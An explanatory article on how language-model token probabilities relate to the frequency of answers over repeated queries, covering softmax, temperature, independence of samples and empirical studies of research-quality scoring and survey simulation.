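# Token probabilities as estimates of how often a language model gives each answer

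## What is counted when a model is asked the same question many times?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT builds its reply by drawing one piece at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and computing again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. People who test models, here called evaluators, therefore often want to know how frequently a model would give each answer.

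The direct way to find out how often a model gives each answer is to ask it the same question many times. Suppose an evaluator writes a multiple-choice question with options A, B and C, adds an instruction to reply with one letter only, and sends it to a model 100 times. Each copy is sent in a fresh context containing nothing else, so the model has no record of its earlier replies. If 66 replies are A, 24 are B and 10 are C, these counts describe the model's tendency to give each answer, much as 100 throws of a loaded die describe its tendency to land on each face.

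An evaluator can also estimate indirectly how often the model gives each answer. The model computed probabilities before it gave any of those replies, and some services return them to the user. An evaluator who can read that A has a probability of 0.66 may see no point in sending the other 99 copies of the question. Relying on the probability is often reasonable, but sometimes the estimate is badly wrong, and understanding why requires knowing what the 0.66 is a probability of.

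### From logits to a drawn token

Models read and write in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A higher logit makes a token more likely, but logits are not yet probabilities: they can be negative, and they do not add up to one. A function called softmax converts them. For a token *i* with logit $z_i$, the probability is

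$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that the user can set. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the total one.

Krishnamurthy works through an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, whose logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The tokens are possible continuations of "The dog chased" in the original, but here they can stand for the letters A, B and C. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum, about 11.2, gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. To draw a token, the program in effect picks a random number between 0 and 1 and returns A if the number is below 0.659, B if it is between 0.659 and 0.901, and C otherwise. The program adds that token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next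 position. This repeats until the program draws a special token that ends the reply or reaches a length limit.

Temperature changes these probabilities without changing the logits. At 0.5 the formula gives 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02; at 2 it gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. (Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46 for the top token, which are arithmetic slips.) As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and a model that gives A a probability of 0.659 at a temperature of 1 would return A 100 times out of 100. So a probability predicts a count only for a stated temperature. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its APIs, lists allowed settings from 0 to 2.

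Services usually report a token probability as its natural logarithm, the logprob. The logprobs for the three letters are −0.417, −1.417 and −2.317. OpenAI's tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that a logprob of 0.0 corresponds to a probability of 100%, and that lower probabilities have negative logprobs. Logprobs are convenient because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Instead of multiplying these probabilities, one can add the logprobs and exponentiate the sum.

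Real logprobs are often more lopsided than the toy ones. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini score journal articles from 1* to 4* and reported the logprobs behind one score. At the digit's position, "3" had a logprob of −0.0032, "2" had −5.7532 and "4" had −9.8782, which correspond to probabilities of 0.9968, 0.0032 and 0.00005. The digit "1" was not among the five most likely tokens, the most they could request, so they gave it a probability of zero.

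### Token probability, answer probability and answer frequency

Three quantities are now in play, and writers on the subject often use one word for all of them.

The **token probability** is what the softmax yields: the probability that the model assigns to one next token, given all the text before it. The **answer probability** is the total probability of all responses that express a given answer, under the settings in use. An answer here is the option or meaning that the evaluator extracts from a response, and many different texts can express it. Writing $x$ for the prompt and $Y_a$ for the set of responses that express the answer $a$,

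$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \in Y_a} \; \prod_t \, p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The **answer frequency** is the share of a finite number of repeated queries in which the answer appeared. The model and its settings determine the first two quantities, but the answer frequency also depends on chance. If one batch of 100 queries gives 66 As, a second might well give 61.

None of the three is the probability of the event the question asks about. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4.1 answered "heads" in every sample for a coin-flip prompt. The frequency of that answer was 1, although the chance of heads is one half.

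In the three-token example, each token is a complete reply and no other reply is possible, so the token probability of A is also its answer probability, 0.659. A frequency of 66 in 100 is the closest that 100 replies can come to this probability.

Token and answer probabilities differ once the vocabulary includes two more tokens: a lower-case "a" with a logit of 0, and the word "The" with a logit of 1.0, which opens the sentence "The answer is …". The softmax over all five tokens gives 0.495 for A, 0.182 for B, 0.074 for C, 0.067 for "a" and 0.182 for "The". If, after "The answer is", the model gives B three times the probability of A and never picks C, the answer probability of A is 0.495 + 0.067 + 0.182 × ¼ = 0.607, and that of B is 0.182 + 0.182 × ¾ = 0.319.

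| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the capital letter | 0.495 | 0.182 | 0.074 |
| The same, rescaled to add up to one | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| Answer probability | 0.607 | 0.319 | 0.074 |
| Answer frequency in one imagined run of 100 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

In the second row, an evaluator keeps only the three capital letters and rescales their probabilities. This gives exactly the same figures as the simpler example, because the new tokens do not change the ratios between the old ones. The row does not show that almost a fifth of the replies now begin with "The", or that B is the answer in 32% of cases rather than 24%.

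This kind of rescaling is common. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) gave models survey questions, requested the 20 most likely first tokens, kept the valid option letters and normalised their probabilities. To keep other first tokens rare, they told the models to answer with a single letter and included three solved examples in that format in the prompt.

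Evaluators can close part of the gap by adding up the probabilities of tokens that represent the same answer. For a question about the 2016 US presidential vote, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, combine the probabilities of tokens such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru". *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) does the same with "red", "Red" and their versions with a leading space. In the example above, this would count the 0.067 for lower-case "a" toward the answer it represents. It would not help with "The", because that token does not yet identify an answer.

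### Why evaluators swap one for another

The most obvious reason to read token probabilities instead of asking a question many times is to save money and time. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, had a model answer 84 policy questions as a member of each of 20 demographic groups. Repeating each combination 20 times took 33,600 queries. Jian and colleagues had 160 questions and 2,420 population groups, which makes 387,200 prompts for each model in each setting. Collecting 100 replies to each prompt would have meant nearly 39 million replies, so they read the probabilities instead and collected 100 replies per prompt only in a comparison on four models.

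Precision is another reason to read the logprobs instead of repeating the query. One article received a 3 with a probability of 0.9968. If the draws follow that figure, 100 repeated queries will return only 3s about 72% of the time, missing the small chance of a 2 that the logprobs show directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the general case for tests in which the model's first token is its answer. Scoring each question by the probability of the correct token, instead of grading one drawn reply, removes the noise from the draw. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, this cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds. Asking every question six times would cut it by five ninths, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds.

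Counts can also stand in for token probabilities, which many services do not provide. When Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, used GPT-4 to grade summaries, the model did not support the output of token probabilities, so they drew 20 replies at a temperature of 1 and used the counts as estimates. OpenAI's reference page now says users can request up to 20 tokens with their logprobs at each position, though it warns that support for parameters varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that its method of reading the probabilities of answer labels was unavailable for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Counting needs only the replies, and it measures answers directly, since a reader can recognise "The answer is B" as a B. But drawing enough replies can be too expensive. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models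 and Humans*, a 2024 paper, describes continued sampling as the ideal substitute for hidden probabilities but uses a single sample because of the cost.

Evaluators make these substitutions in at least three kinds of work:

- **AI judges.** A model grades a text, and the evaluator averages the possible scores, either weighting each by its token probability, as Liu and colleagues proposed, or taking the mean of several replies, eight in the case of *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026).
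- **Surveys put to models.** Researchers have a model answer as a member of some population would, and compare the spread of its answers with that of real respondents.
- **Rates of behaviour.** Evaluators estimate how often a model does something, perhaps something harmful, that may be too rare to show up in a count.

For judges that return a verdict instead of a score, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of the tokens that express YES by the total probability of those that express YES or NO. It argues that sampling a single verdict throws away most of the information in that ratio. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that *n* samples will almost always contain no instance of a behaviour whose probability is far below 1/*n*, so a count cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from a much smaller one. That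 paper varies the input and always takes the model's top token, instead of asking one question repeatedly, but counting has the same problem in both cases.

### The claim

Citing Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), Thelwall and Yang write that token probabilities "may give a good approximation" of how often each token would be the answer if the same query were sent many times. They restrict the use of token probabilities to questions whose answer is a single token, and warn that the first token of a reply may belong to a preliminary comment. They then check the claim against ChatGPT's scores.

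Gong and colleagues did not use the same shortcut themselves, but they describe it in opinion research, where some researchers use next-token probabilities from a single generation to estimate the responses they would get by repeating the query. Their description is slightly broader than Thelwall and Yang's because it refers to responses rather than tokens. That difference matters in the five-token example, where the capital letter B would open about 18% of replies, matching its token probability, but B would be the answer in about 32%.

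## Why should a token probability predict how often an answer appears?

In the earlier example, the model can reply only A, B or C, with token probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. We can relate these probabilities to the number of times each answer appears using the same argument statisticians use for a loaded die.

Start with three queries. If the draws are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities of another, the chance of the replies A, A, B in that order is 0.659 × 0.659 × 0.242, or 0.105. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A are equally likely, so the chance of two As and one B in some order is three times as large, 0.315. The same reasoning for *n* queries gives the multinomial distribution:

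$$P(n_A, n_B, n_C) = \frac{n!}{n_A!\,n_B!\,n_C!}\; p_A^{\,n_A}\, p_B^{\,n_B}\, p_C^{\,n_C}$$

The fraction counts the orders in which the replies could arrive, and the product is the probability of any one such order.

If each reply scores 1 when it is A and 0 otherwise, the average score per query is 0.659, so the expected total over 100 queries is 65.9 and the expected share of As is 0.659. The share in a single batch will usually differ slightly from this. If the draws are independent, the variance of the share over $n$ queries is $p_A(1-p_A)/n$, so its standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points for 100 queries and about half a point for 10,000.

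Because the variance shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, the chance that the answer's observed frequency differs from $p_A$ by more than any fixed margin also shrinks towards zero. This is the law of large numbers. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a difference of five percentage points or more is no greater than $p_A(1-p_A)/(0.05^2\,n)$, which is at most 1% for 10,000 queries.

The method for scoring models in *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each question has a fixed underlying probability for each category of answer. An evaluator could learn these probabilities exactly only from infinitely many trials; the paper's experiments on mathematics problems use 80. To check the method, the researchers replace the models with biased coins whose probabilities they set themselves and therefore know.

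The argument also implies that an evaluator can use token probabilities instead of sampling answers repeatedly. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no". They interpreted a 90% probability of "yes" as meaning that 90% of a population of simulated respondents would agree. The multinomial argument supports this interpretation if each simulated respondent stands for one fresh query, but it doesn't show that real people would answer in the same proportions.

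### The model does not have to be right

A token probability should predict how often an answer appears because the program uses that probability to choose the output. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain, by contrast, can be wrong because it has no effect on the weather. *Prεεmpt* (2025), a paper on protecting sensitive information in prompts, defines a model as a deterministic algorithm that returns a probability distribution, and a response as a random variable sampled token by token from what the algorithm returns, so all the randomness comes from the sampling.

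The long-run frequency of an answer matches its probability by construction. A model that assigns a probability of 0.659 to a false answer will give that answer about 66 times in 100.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. With the models' reasoning switched off, they read the probabilities of the first output token. OLMo3-7B-Think assigned 69.4% to the digit 3, 15.5% to 7 and 0.02% to 1. These probabilities are far from uniform, but the best prediction of how often the model would print a 3 is still 69.4% rather than the instructed 10%.

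Answer counts likewise reflect the model's own probabilities rather than the ones it was told to use. In another test, Gu and colleagues asked Gemini-3.1 Pro, in 1,024 separate calls, to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. The model chose server C in 70% of the calls and server D in 0.1%. An attacker who noticed this pattern and attacked D would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choices were uniform.

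### What has to hold

The argument rests on six assumptions.

1. The service draws from the distribution it reports. If it reports probabilities at a temperature of 1 but draws at 0.5, the evaluator reads 0.659 and then sees A in 86% of replies. Truncation distorts the shares too. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches 0.9. Here A and B are enough, so C never appears and A rises to 0.731.

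2. Every query has the same context. A token probability belongs to one exact text, and *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* reports that Llama-2 and Gemma (7B) were particularly sensitive to the white space in a prompt. If half the queries use a version that gives A a probability of 0.66 and half use one that gives it 0.30, the share of As will approach 0.48, which is correct for neither version.

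3. The draws are independent. If only this fails, the expected share is still 0.659, because the calculation of the average never used independence. The share may no longer settle there, though. Imagine a service that stores its first reply and returns it to the next 99 queries. Each reply, taken alone, has a 0.659 chance of being A, but the count of As can only be 0 or 100. Milder dependence does milder damage: if every pair of replies has a correlation of 0.05, 100 replies fix the share only as precisely as 17 independent ones would.

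4. The distribution stays fixed. Thelwall and Yang note that for most models the probabilities vary between identical prompts. If they vary afresh and independently with each query, the counts are still multinomial, but they centre on the average distribution, and a single logprob is only one noisy reading of it. If the provider changes the model halfway through, the counts mix two distributions.

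5. The token that the evaluator reads settles the answer. The word "The" did not do so in the earlier five-token example. Gu and colleagues mention the actions "move left" and "move right", which share a first token, so that the probability of "move" leaves the direction open.

6. The evaluator counts every token that expresses the answer. In the five-token example, ignoring the lower-case "a" puts A at 0.495 when its two spellings total 0.562. Rescaling then spreads the missing probability over all three options, so that B comes out at 0.24 instead of 0.22.

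Some of these failures affect only the logprob. If a service samples at a different temperature, or the evaluator reads too early a token or misses a spelling of the answer, repeated queries still give a sound estimate of the answer probability. Mixed contexts, dependent draws and a changing model make the counts from repeated queries unreliable.

### Do replies to the same prompt depend on each other?

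Independence needs some care, because a model's output is full of dependence of another kind. Each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it, so a reply that opens with "The" is much more likely to continue with "answer" than one that opens with "A". But the conditioning text contains only the prompt and the earlier tokens of the same reply. Nothing from any other reply enters it. For two fresh replies $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$,

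$$P(y, y' \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\,P(y' \mid x)$$

which is the definition of independence, given the prompt and the model. Hands of cards work the same way. The cards within a hand depend on each other, since no card can appear twice, but if the dealer collects and shuffles the whole pack between deals, one hand tells a player nothing about the next.

Żatuchin (2026) argues in *The Dice Roll Method* that repeated replies are not independent draws, because tokens within a reply depend on each other and because the replies share a prompt, a model and a snapshot (a fixed version of the model). The paper proposes a protocol for measuring which brands models recommend. Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the protocol in a commercial product.

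The first reason fails because tokens depend on each other only within a reply. The second is partly true. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one question with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1. Someone picks one of the questions at random and tells a listener only that the first reply was "yes". The listener can infer that it was probably the question with the higher rate, so the chance that a second reply to it is also "yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If the listener already knows which question was picked, the first reply adds no information, and the chance stays at 0.9 or 0.1.

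The general rule is the law of total covariance. Write $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ for the scores of two replies to the same question, and $q$ for the combination of question and model:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2 \mid q)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid q]\big)$$

For fresh queries to an unchanging model, the first term is zero. The second measures how much the average score varies across questions or models. It is positive when an evaluator pools several questions or models, and zero for one question and one model, which is the case that matters for predicting an answer's frequency.

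Other writers on evaluation also treat repeated answers as independent for a given question but not when pooled across questions. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) assumes that repeated runs are independent given an input. Miller divides the variance of an averaged answer by the number of repeats, which is correct only if the repeats are uncorrelated, and warns that pooling the answers to all the questions violates independence. The UK's AI Security Institute describes evaluation data as repetitions nested within questions, subject areas and models.

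Żatuchin also cites a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), to support using mixed models, which give each group of observations its own baseline. The report uses these models to estimate accuracy on all questions similar to those in a benchmark, rather than on the benchmark's own fixed questions. Generalising to new questions requires a model of how questions differ, but estimating how often one answer follows one prompt does not.

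Żatuchin's figures fit the pooling explanation better than the token explanation. One study asked each of three models 250 questions, five times per question. Differences between question-and-model pairs accounted for 83.8% of the variance in the number of brands named, on a logarithmic scale. Under the fitted model, that percentage is also the correlation between two replies from the same pair when all the pairs are pooled. For Gemini alone, the figure was 84.5%. In another study, Gemini answered five versions of a single gift question ten times each, and the figure was 6.7%, with data compatible with zero. The two studies counted brands differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But Gemini wrote its replies token by token in both, so dependence between tokens cannot explain why the correlation nearly disappeared when the questions were alike.

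The paper's main recommendation also relies on the independence that Żatuchin disputes. It is a mixed model with a separate baseline for each prompt and model, and a standard model of this kind treats repeated replies as independent around that baseline. The alternative is a block bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling runs of neighbouring replies. This would be useful if each reply resembled the one before, but the paper does not show such a resemblance. The error in the average brand count fell with the square root of the number of replies, as it would for independent draws, but Żatuchin acknowledges that the bootstrap produces this rate whatever the data and so "carries no information about autocorrelation". A comparison of the early and late halves of a 36-minute run found no significant shift in the counts (p = 0.26). This test is weak, as Żatuchin acknowledges, and it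 concerns drift more than the influence of one reply on the next.

Hidden state could still make replies depend on one another, so Żatuchin's caution is reasonable. Replies could come from a shared cache, or a service could change during a run, making neighbouring replies more alike than distant ones. Gu and colleagues found a related problem when they let Gemini models write and run Python code to pick a digit. Every query had a fresh context, but the picks repeated across queries because the environment that ran the code behaved deterministically, probably starting from the same random seed each time. Telling the models to seed the generator from the current time helped, provided that they followed the instruction and the calls did not run almost simultaneously.

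### Asking again in the same conversation

If an evaluator repeats the question within one conversation, or requests 100 answers in one reply, the answers are not independent, because each one follows text that contains the earlier ones. The second answer has the probability $p(a_2 \mid x, a_1)$, so the token probability read at the start applies only to the first.

The expected share, as well as its margin of error, can then be wrong. Suppose a model gives A as its first answer with probability 0.9 and afterwards alternates between A and B. Over 100 answers, the share of As is half, and collecting more answers will not bring it to 0.9.

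Gu and colleagues measured the effect by asking Gemini-2.5-Pro in four ways to pick digits uniformly from 0 to 9. They used fresh queries, queries that listed all the earlier picks, queries that mentioned only the last pick, and requests for 1,024 digits in a single reply. For each sequence, they computed the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a digit and the digit a given number of places later (the lag). Independent draws should give values near zero at every lag.

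With the full history in the prompt, the autocorrelation was small and fairly close to that of the fresh queries, but it was negative for roughly the first ten lags because the model tended to avoid digits it had recently picked. Gemini's reasoning summaries described the earlier picks as irrelevant, but the tendency still appeared. Mentioning only the last pick had a much stronger effect. The model alternated between low digits (1 and 2) and 7, so the autocorrelation changed sign at every lag. In the single long replies, the digits could fall into a pattern that repeated every ten places.

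The share of each digit also changed. Fresh queries produced a lopsided distribution, with a p-value below $10^{-300}$ in a test of uniformity. The answers could still be independent, as throws of a loaded die are. When the model could see the full history, the shares were reasonably close to uniform. This helps a user who wants random digits, but it misleads an evaluator who wants to know how often the model picks 7 when asked once, because the history changes the distribution being measured.

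Sequences of this kind can also look more reliable than they are. If a 1,000-digit reply cycles through all ten digits, each digit makes up exactly 10% of it. In 1,000 independent uniform draws, each share would typically miss 10% by about one percentage point. The exact shares come from the cycle and don't show how often the model would give each digit in response to a fresh query. Gu and colleagues saw this difference when they requested many separate lists. The first digit, the only one with no others before it, did not follow the uniform distribution across lists, even though a list as a whole sometimes came close.

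## How closely do probabilities and frequencies agree when tested?

Thelwall and Yang tested the prediction on a commercial service, where they could see the probabilities and the replies but not the program that sampled the replies. They mainly wanted to find a cheap way to rank research by quality. The last of their three research questions was whether the probabilities predicted the scores from other runs.

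They used 96,800 journal articles that UK universities submitted to the Research Excellence Framework 2021 (REF), a national evaluation in which expert panels score research from 1* (nationally relevant) to 4* (world leading). They gave ChatGPT 4o-mini a slightly adapted version of the panels' guidelines, along with an article's title and abstract. They told it to answer with one of the four scores and then stop. They ran this query five times for each article in April 2025.

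Thelwall and Yang limited replies to five tokens so that the first score to appear would be the verdict rather than part of a discussion. Most replies opened with "Score:", so they searched each reply for the first token that was a score and rescaled the probabilities of the valid scores at that position. This gives a profile such as 0-0-82-18, which means no chance of 1* or 2*, an 82% chance of 3* and an 18% chance of 4*.

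### Comparing a profile with the other runs

Five replies are too few to estimate reliably how often the model would give each score to one article, so Thelwall and Yang pooled the articles. They treated each profile as a prediction about the other four runs on the same article. For each profile, they gathered every run that had produced it, on any article, and tallied the scores from the other four runs in each case.

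In the paper's worked example, two of an article's five runs produce the profile 0-10-60-30, whose top score is 3*. The other three runs produce a profile whose top score is 4*. Each of the first two runs is compared with the other four, which give one 3* and three 4*s, so the article adds two 3*s and six 4*s to the counts for 0-10-60-30. If no other article had that profile, the observed shares would be 25% for 3* and 75% for 4*, against predictions of 60% and 30%.

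They measured the mismatch with what they call the mean absolute deviation. In the example, the predictions for the four scores miss by 0, 10, 35 and 45 percentage points, which add up to 90 out of a possible 200. Half the total, 45%, is the share of replies that would have to change to match the prediction. The overall figure gives more weight to profiles that occurred more often.

The token probabilities "closely - but not exactly" matched ChatGPT's outputs. Thelwall and Yang show the deviations in a bar chart but don't give their values. They also plot some common profiles separately, which they say they chose because the discrepancies were larger than for the most common profiles.

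In the most common profiles, 3* or 4* had a probability of 100%. A model's answer is easy to predict when the model is practically certain to give it, and these easy cases dominate the result because frequent profiles count for more. Agreement on an 82/18 split would be more impressive, but a small overall deviation is only weak evidence that probabilities and frequencies agree in such cases.

Thelwall and Yang also don't make clear which scores they counted. Their worked example uses the score with the highest percentage in each profile as that run's score. Elsewhere, they treat the "main response" and the most probable score as the same thing, but a service that draws at random will sometimes return a less probable score. Counting the scores that ChatGPT returned would test frequencies. But if they counted the most probable scores, an article with a steady 82/18 profile would count as 3*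 every time, and the measure would show a deviation of 36 points even if the replies followed the probabilities perfectly.

### Percentages that the model wrote out

Thelwall and Yang also used a separate prompt to ask ChatGPT directly for the percentage likelihood that an article belonged to each of the four categories. More than half of the replies contained the same four numbers: 10% for 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*.

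These written percentages predicted the scores badly. For articles with the most common profile, they implied that 40% of scores would be 3*, but over 90% were. The figure for 3* was therefore more than 50 points too low, and the figures for the other three scores were together more than 50 points too high, so the deviation for this profile must exceed 100 points. Almost every table gave 1* a 10% chance, although ChatGPT never awarded that score.

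The contrast with token probabilities is less clear than it appears, because a reply to this prompt contains four percentages and no single score, so a run's "score" has to be inferred from the table. If it is the category with the highest percentage, as in the worked example, a model that keeps writing 10-20-40-30 will appear to award 3* every time. The 90% figure would then partly reflect how often ChatGPT repeated its most common table.

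The question in the prompt is also about the article, not about ChatGPT's future replies. A human assessor could think that a paper had a 40% chance of being a 3* and still answer "3*" all five times they were asked, because no other score was more likely. The assessor's percentages would then predict their own answers badly, but that would not make the percentages wrong about the paper.

Still, there are other reasons to distrust the written percentages. Scores calculated from them correlated much less strongly with research quality than ChatGPT's ordinary scores did. Thelwall and Yang suspect that ChatGPT was reproducing a likely-looking pattern that depended little on the article, although they acknowledge having no direct evidence for this.

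### Five readings of one article

The token probabilities also varied somewhat between runs. For one article, Thelwall and Yang print the results of all five runs. Four replies were identical, "Score: 3*", but two of them came with probabilities of 82% for 3* and 18% for 4*, and the other two with 92% and 8%. The fifth reply was formatted slightly differently and had probabilities of 90% and 10%.

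An evaluator with only one of these readings might expect 18 scores of 4* in 100 queries, or only 8, depending on the reading. The average of the five readings gives 12.4. The five replies are not enough to tell which estimate is most accurate, because all of them were 3*. If each run drew its score from its own reported probabilities, there was about a 51% chance that all five would be 3* (0.90 × 0.82 × 0.92 × 0.82 × 0.92).

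Five Qwen models also show this instability, which *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) measures by sending them the same text repeatedly. Thelwall and Yang recommend running the query five times and averaging the probability-weighted scores, which reduces the error from any single run.

Unstable readings also affect the pooled comparison. An article can be placed in the 82/18 group because one reading gave 4* an unusually high probability. Its other runs will then tend to give 4* a lower probability, so the observed share of 4*s will fall below 18% even if every answer is sampled according to its probability. This could explain some of the small mismatch.

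### What pooling can hide

Suppose two articles each have a predicted profile of 50% for 3* and 50% for 4*, but the model always gives one a 3* and the other a 4*. The pooled scores are half 3* and half 4*, so the deviation is zero even though the prediction is badly wrong for both articles.

The pooled comparison measures calibration, which is whether, among all the cases with a predicted probability of 18%, the outcome occurs about 18% of the time. Good calibration is expected if each probability is right, but it does not show that each one is. Checking whether 18% is right for a particular article requires many replies about that article, because with four other runs the observed share of 4*s can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

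The study's 484,000 runs are plenty for estimating the average behaviour of a common profile, but they do not solve this problem because there are still only five per article. Thelwall and Yang also tested only one version of one model, with a short prompt and single-digit answers. Their description of the method does not give the temperature, although the expected frequencies depend on it.

### Matching frequencies and matching human judgement

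The study's main result is about how well ChatGPT's ranking of articles agreed with their quality. REF policy was to destroy the scores of individual articles and publish only the percentage of each department's work at each quality level, so Thelwall and Yang used a department's average score as a proxy for the quality of each of its articles.

Each profile was converted into a probability-weighted score. For example, 0-0-82-18, which means an 82% probability of a 3 and an 18% probability of a 4, became 3.18. These weighted scores had the highest correlation with the quality proxy in 24 of the 34 fields, and those 24 contained 98% of the articles. The other 10 were mostly small fields in the arts and humanities.

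The probabilities seem to have caused the improvement. With the short prompt, the plain scores did worse than scores from an older prompt that let ChatGPT discuss the article first, but the weighted scores did better than both. An article scored 3* with an 18% chance of 4* probably differs in quality from one scored 3* with no chance of 4*, yet both get the same plain score.

But a good ranking does not require accurate frequencies. For example, token probabilities might put the chances of a 4* at 10%, 20% and 30% for three articles, while the model actually gives them 4*s in 1%, 4% and 9% of replies. All three probabilities are more than three times too high, but they put the articles in the right order, and a rank correlation depends only on the order. The result in 24 fields supports using token probabilities to rank articles, but provides little evidence about whether they predict how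 often the model gives each answer when asked repeatedly.

### Averaging repeated scores in other models

If the less common scores carry information about quality, averaging the scores from several replies should help for the same reason that weighting scores by probability does. The benefit should depend on how often the score changes between runs.

Thelwall (2025), in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, scored 104,187 REF articles five times each with Gemma-3-27b, a downloadable Google model. All five scores were identical for 95.7% of the articles. Averaging the five scores raised the correlation with the quality proxy by 0.1% to 2%, depending on the subject area. With Google's Gemini, only 45% of articles received five identical scores, and averaging raised the correlation by 8%.

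If every article had the same chance of receiving its usual score, that chance would need to be about 99% for Gemma and 85% for Gemini to produce these percentages, since 0.99 and 0.85 raised to the fifth power are close to 0.957 and 0.45. Articles will differ in practice, but the calculation shows how little Gemma's scores varied, which limited what averaging could add.

Thelwall concluded that repetition does not always bring improvement. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) later tested models of several sizes, including Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, on 2,780 articles in health and life sciences. An average of five scores agreed better with human judgement than a single score did in all 16 comparisons. The two findings seem to conflict but are compatible, because even a 0.1% improvement would count in the later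 study.

The wording of the prompt can change how much a model's scores vary. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 prompts on the same 2,780 articles, sending each prompt to Gemma ten times per article. The score changed between runs in about 1% of cases when prompts asked for a whole-number score based on the title and abstract, and in 29.3% when they allowed "a value between" the whole numbers. The prompts that produced more variable scores also ranked the articles better.

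The same study offers an indirect check on the link between probabilities and repeated answers. For a small ChatGPT model (GPT-4.1-mini according to the methods, 4o-mini according to the results), it compares plain scores with probability-weighted ones:

| Correlation with human scores | Plain score | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the 58 prompts taken singly | 0.400 | 0.486 |
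| Scores averaged over all 58 prompts | 0.523 | 0.523 |

One would expect this pattern if the replies follow the probabilities. Each plain score would then equal the weighted score plus random error from the draw. Averaging 58 plain scores would remove most of that error, so the weighted scores would lose their initial advantage, as they did. However, the 58 prompts were worded differently, so they were not strictly repeated queries, and equal correlations do not prove that the underlying scores were equal.

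None of these studies compares how often a model gave each score with that score's token probability. In Thelwall's runs, Gemma usually gave its score within a written report, so a single token probability read before the report began would not have been the right prediction of how often it gave each score.

### Other comparisons of logprobs with repeated answers

An appendix to *MORABLES*, a benchmark in which models choose the moral of a fable from five options, compares the accuracy of two ways of getting a model's answer. For 100 fables, it used either the answer drawn at a temperature of 1 or the answer with the highest logprob in the same run. Over three runs, Llama 3.3 70B's drawn answers were correct 70.0% of the time and its top-logprob answers 71.0%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 83.0% and 81.5%. The ranges of variation overlapped, so the two methods were about equally accurate.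 Because the comparison measures accuracy, it doesn't directly test whether probabilities match frequencies.

However, drawn answers can follow the probabilities exactly and still be less accurate than the most probable answer, so the argument about frequencies does not predict equal accuracy. If a model gives the correct moral a probability of 0.6 on every question, about 60% of its drawn answers will be right, while its most probable answer will always be right. The two accuracies may be nearly equal in *MORABLES* because the top answer usually had almost all the probability, or because drawing made about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. The near-equality is useful for scoring that benchmark, but it is not evidence that a model will give an answer with a probability of 0.7 in 70 of 100 draws.

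Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CausalBN-Bench*, came closer to collecting the data needed to compare probabilities with frequencies. They asked models whether one variable causes another, repeated each question at a temperature of 0.7, and recorded the probability of "yes" each time. Judgements based on the average probability were more accurate than single yes-or-no answers for GPT-4-Turbo (72.4% against 69.9%) but less accurate for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA (27.9% against 29.0%). These figures measure agreement with the correct causal relationships. A direct test of the prediction would have compared the probability of "yes" for each question with how often the model replied "yes".

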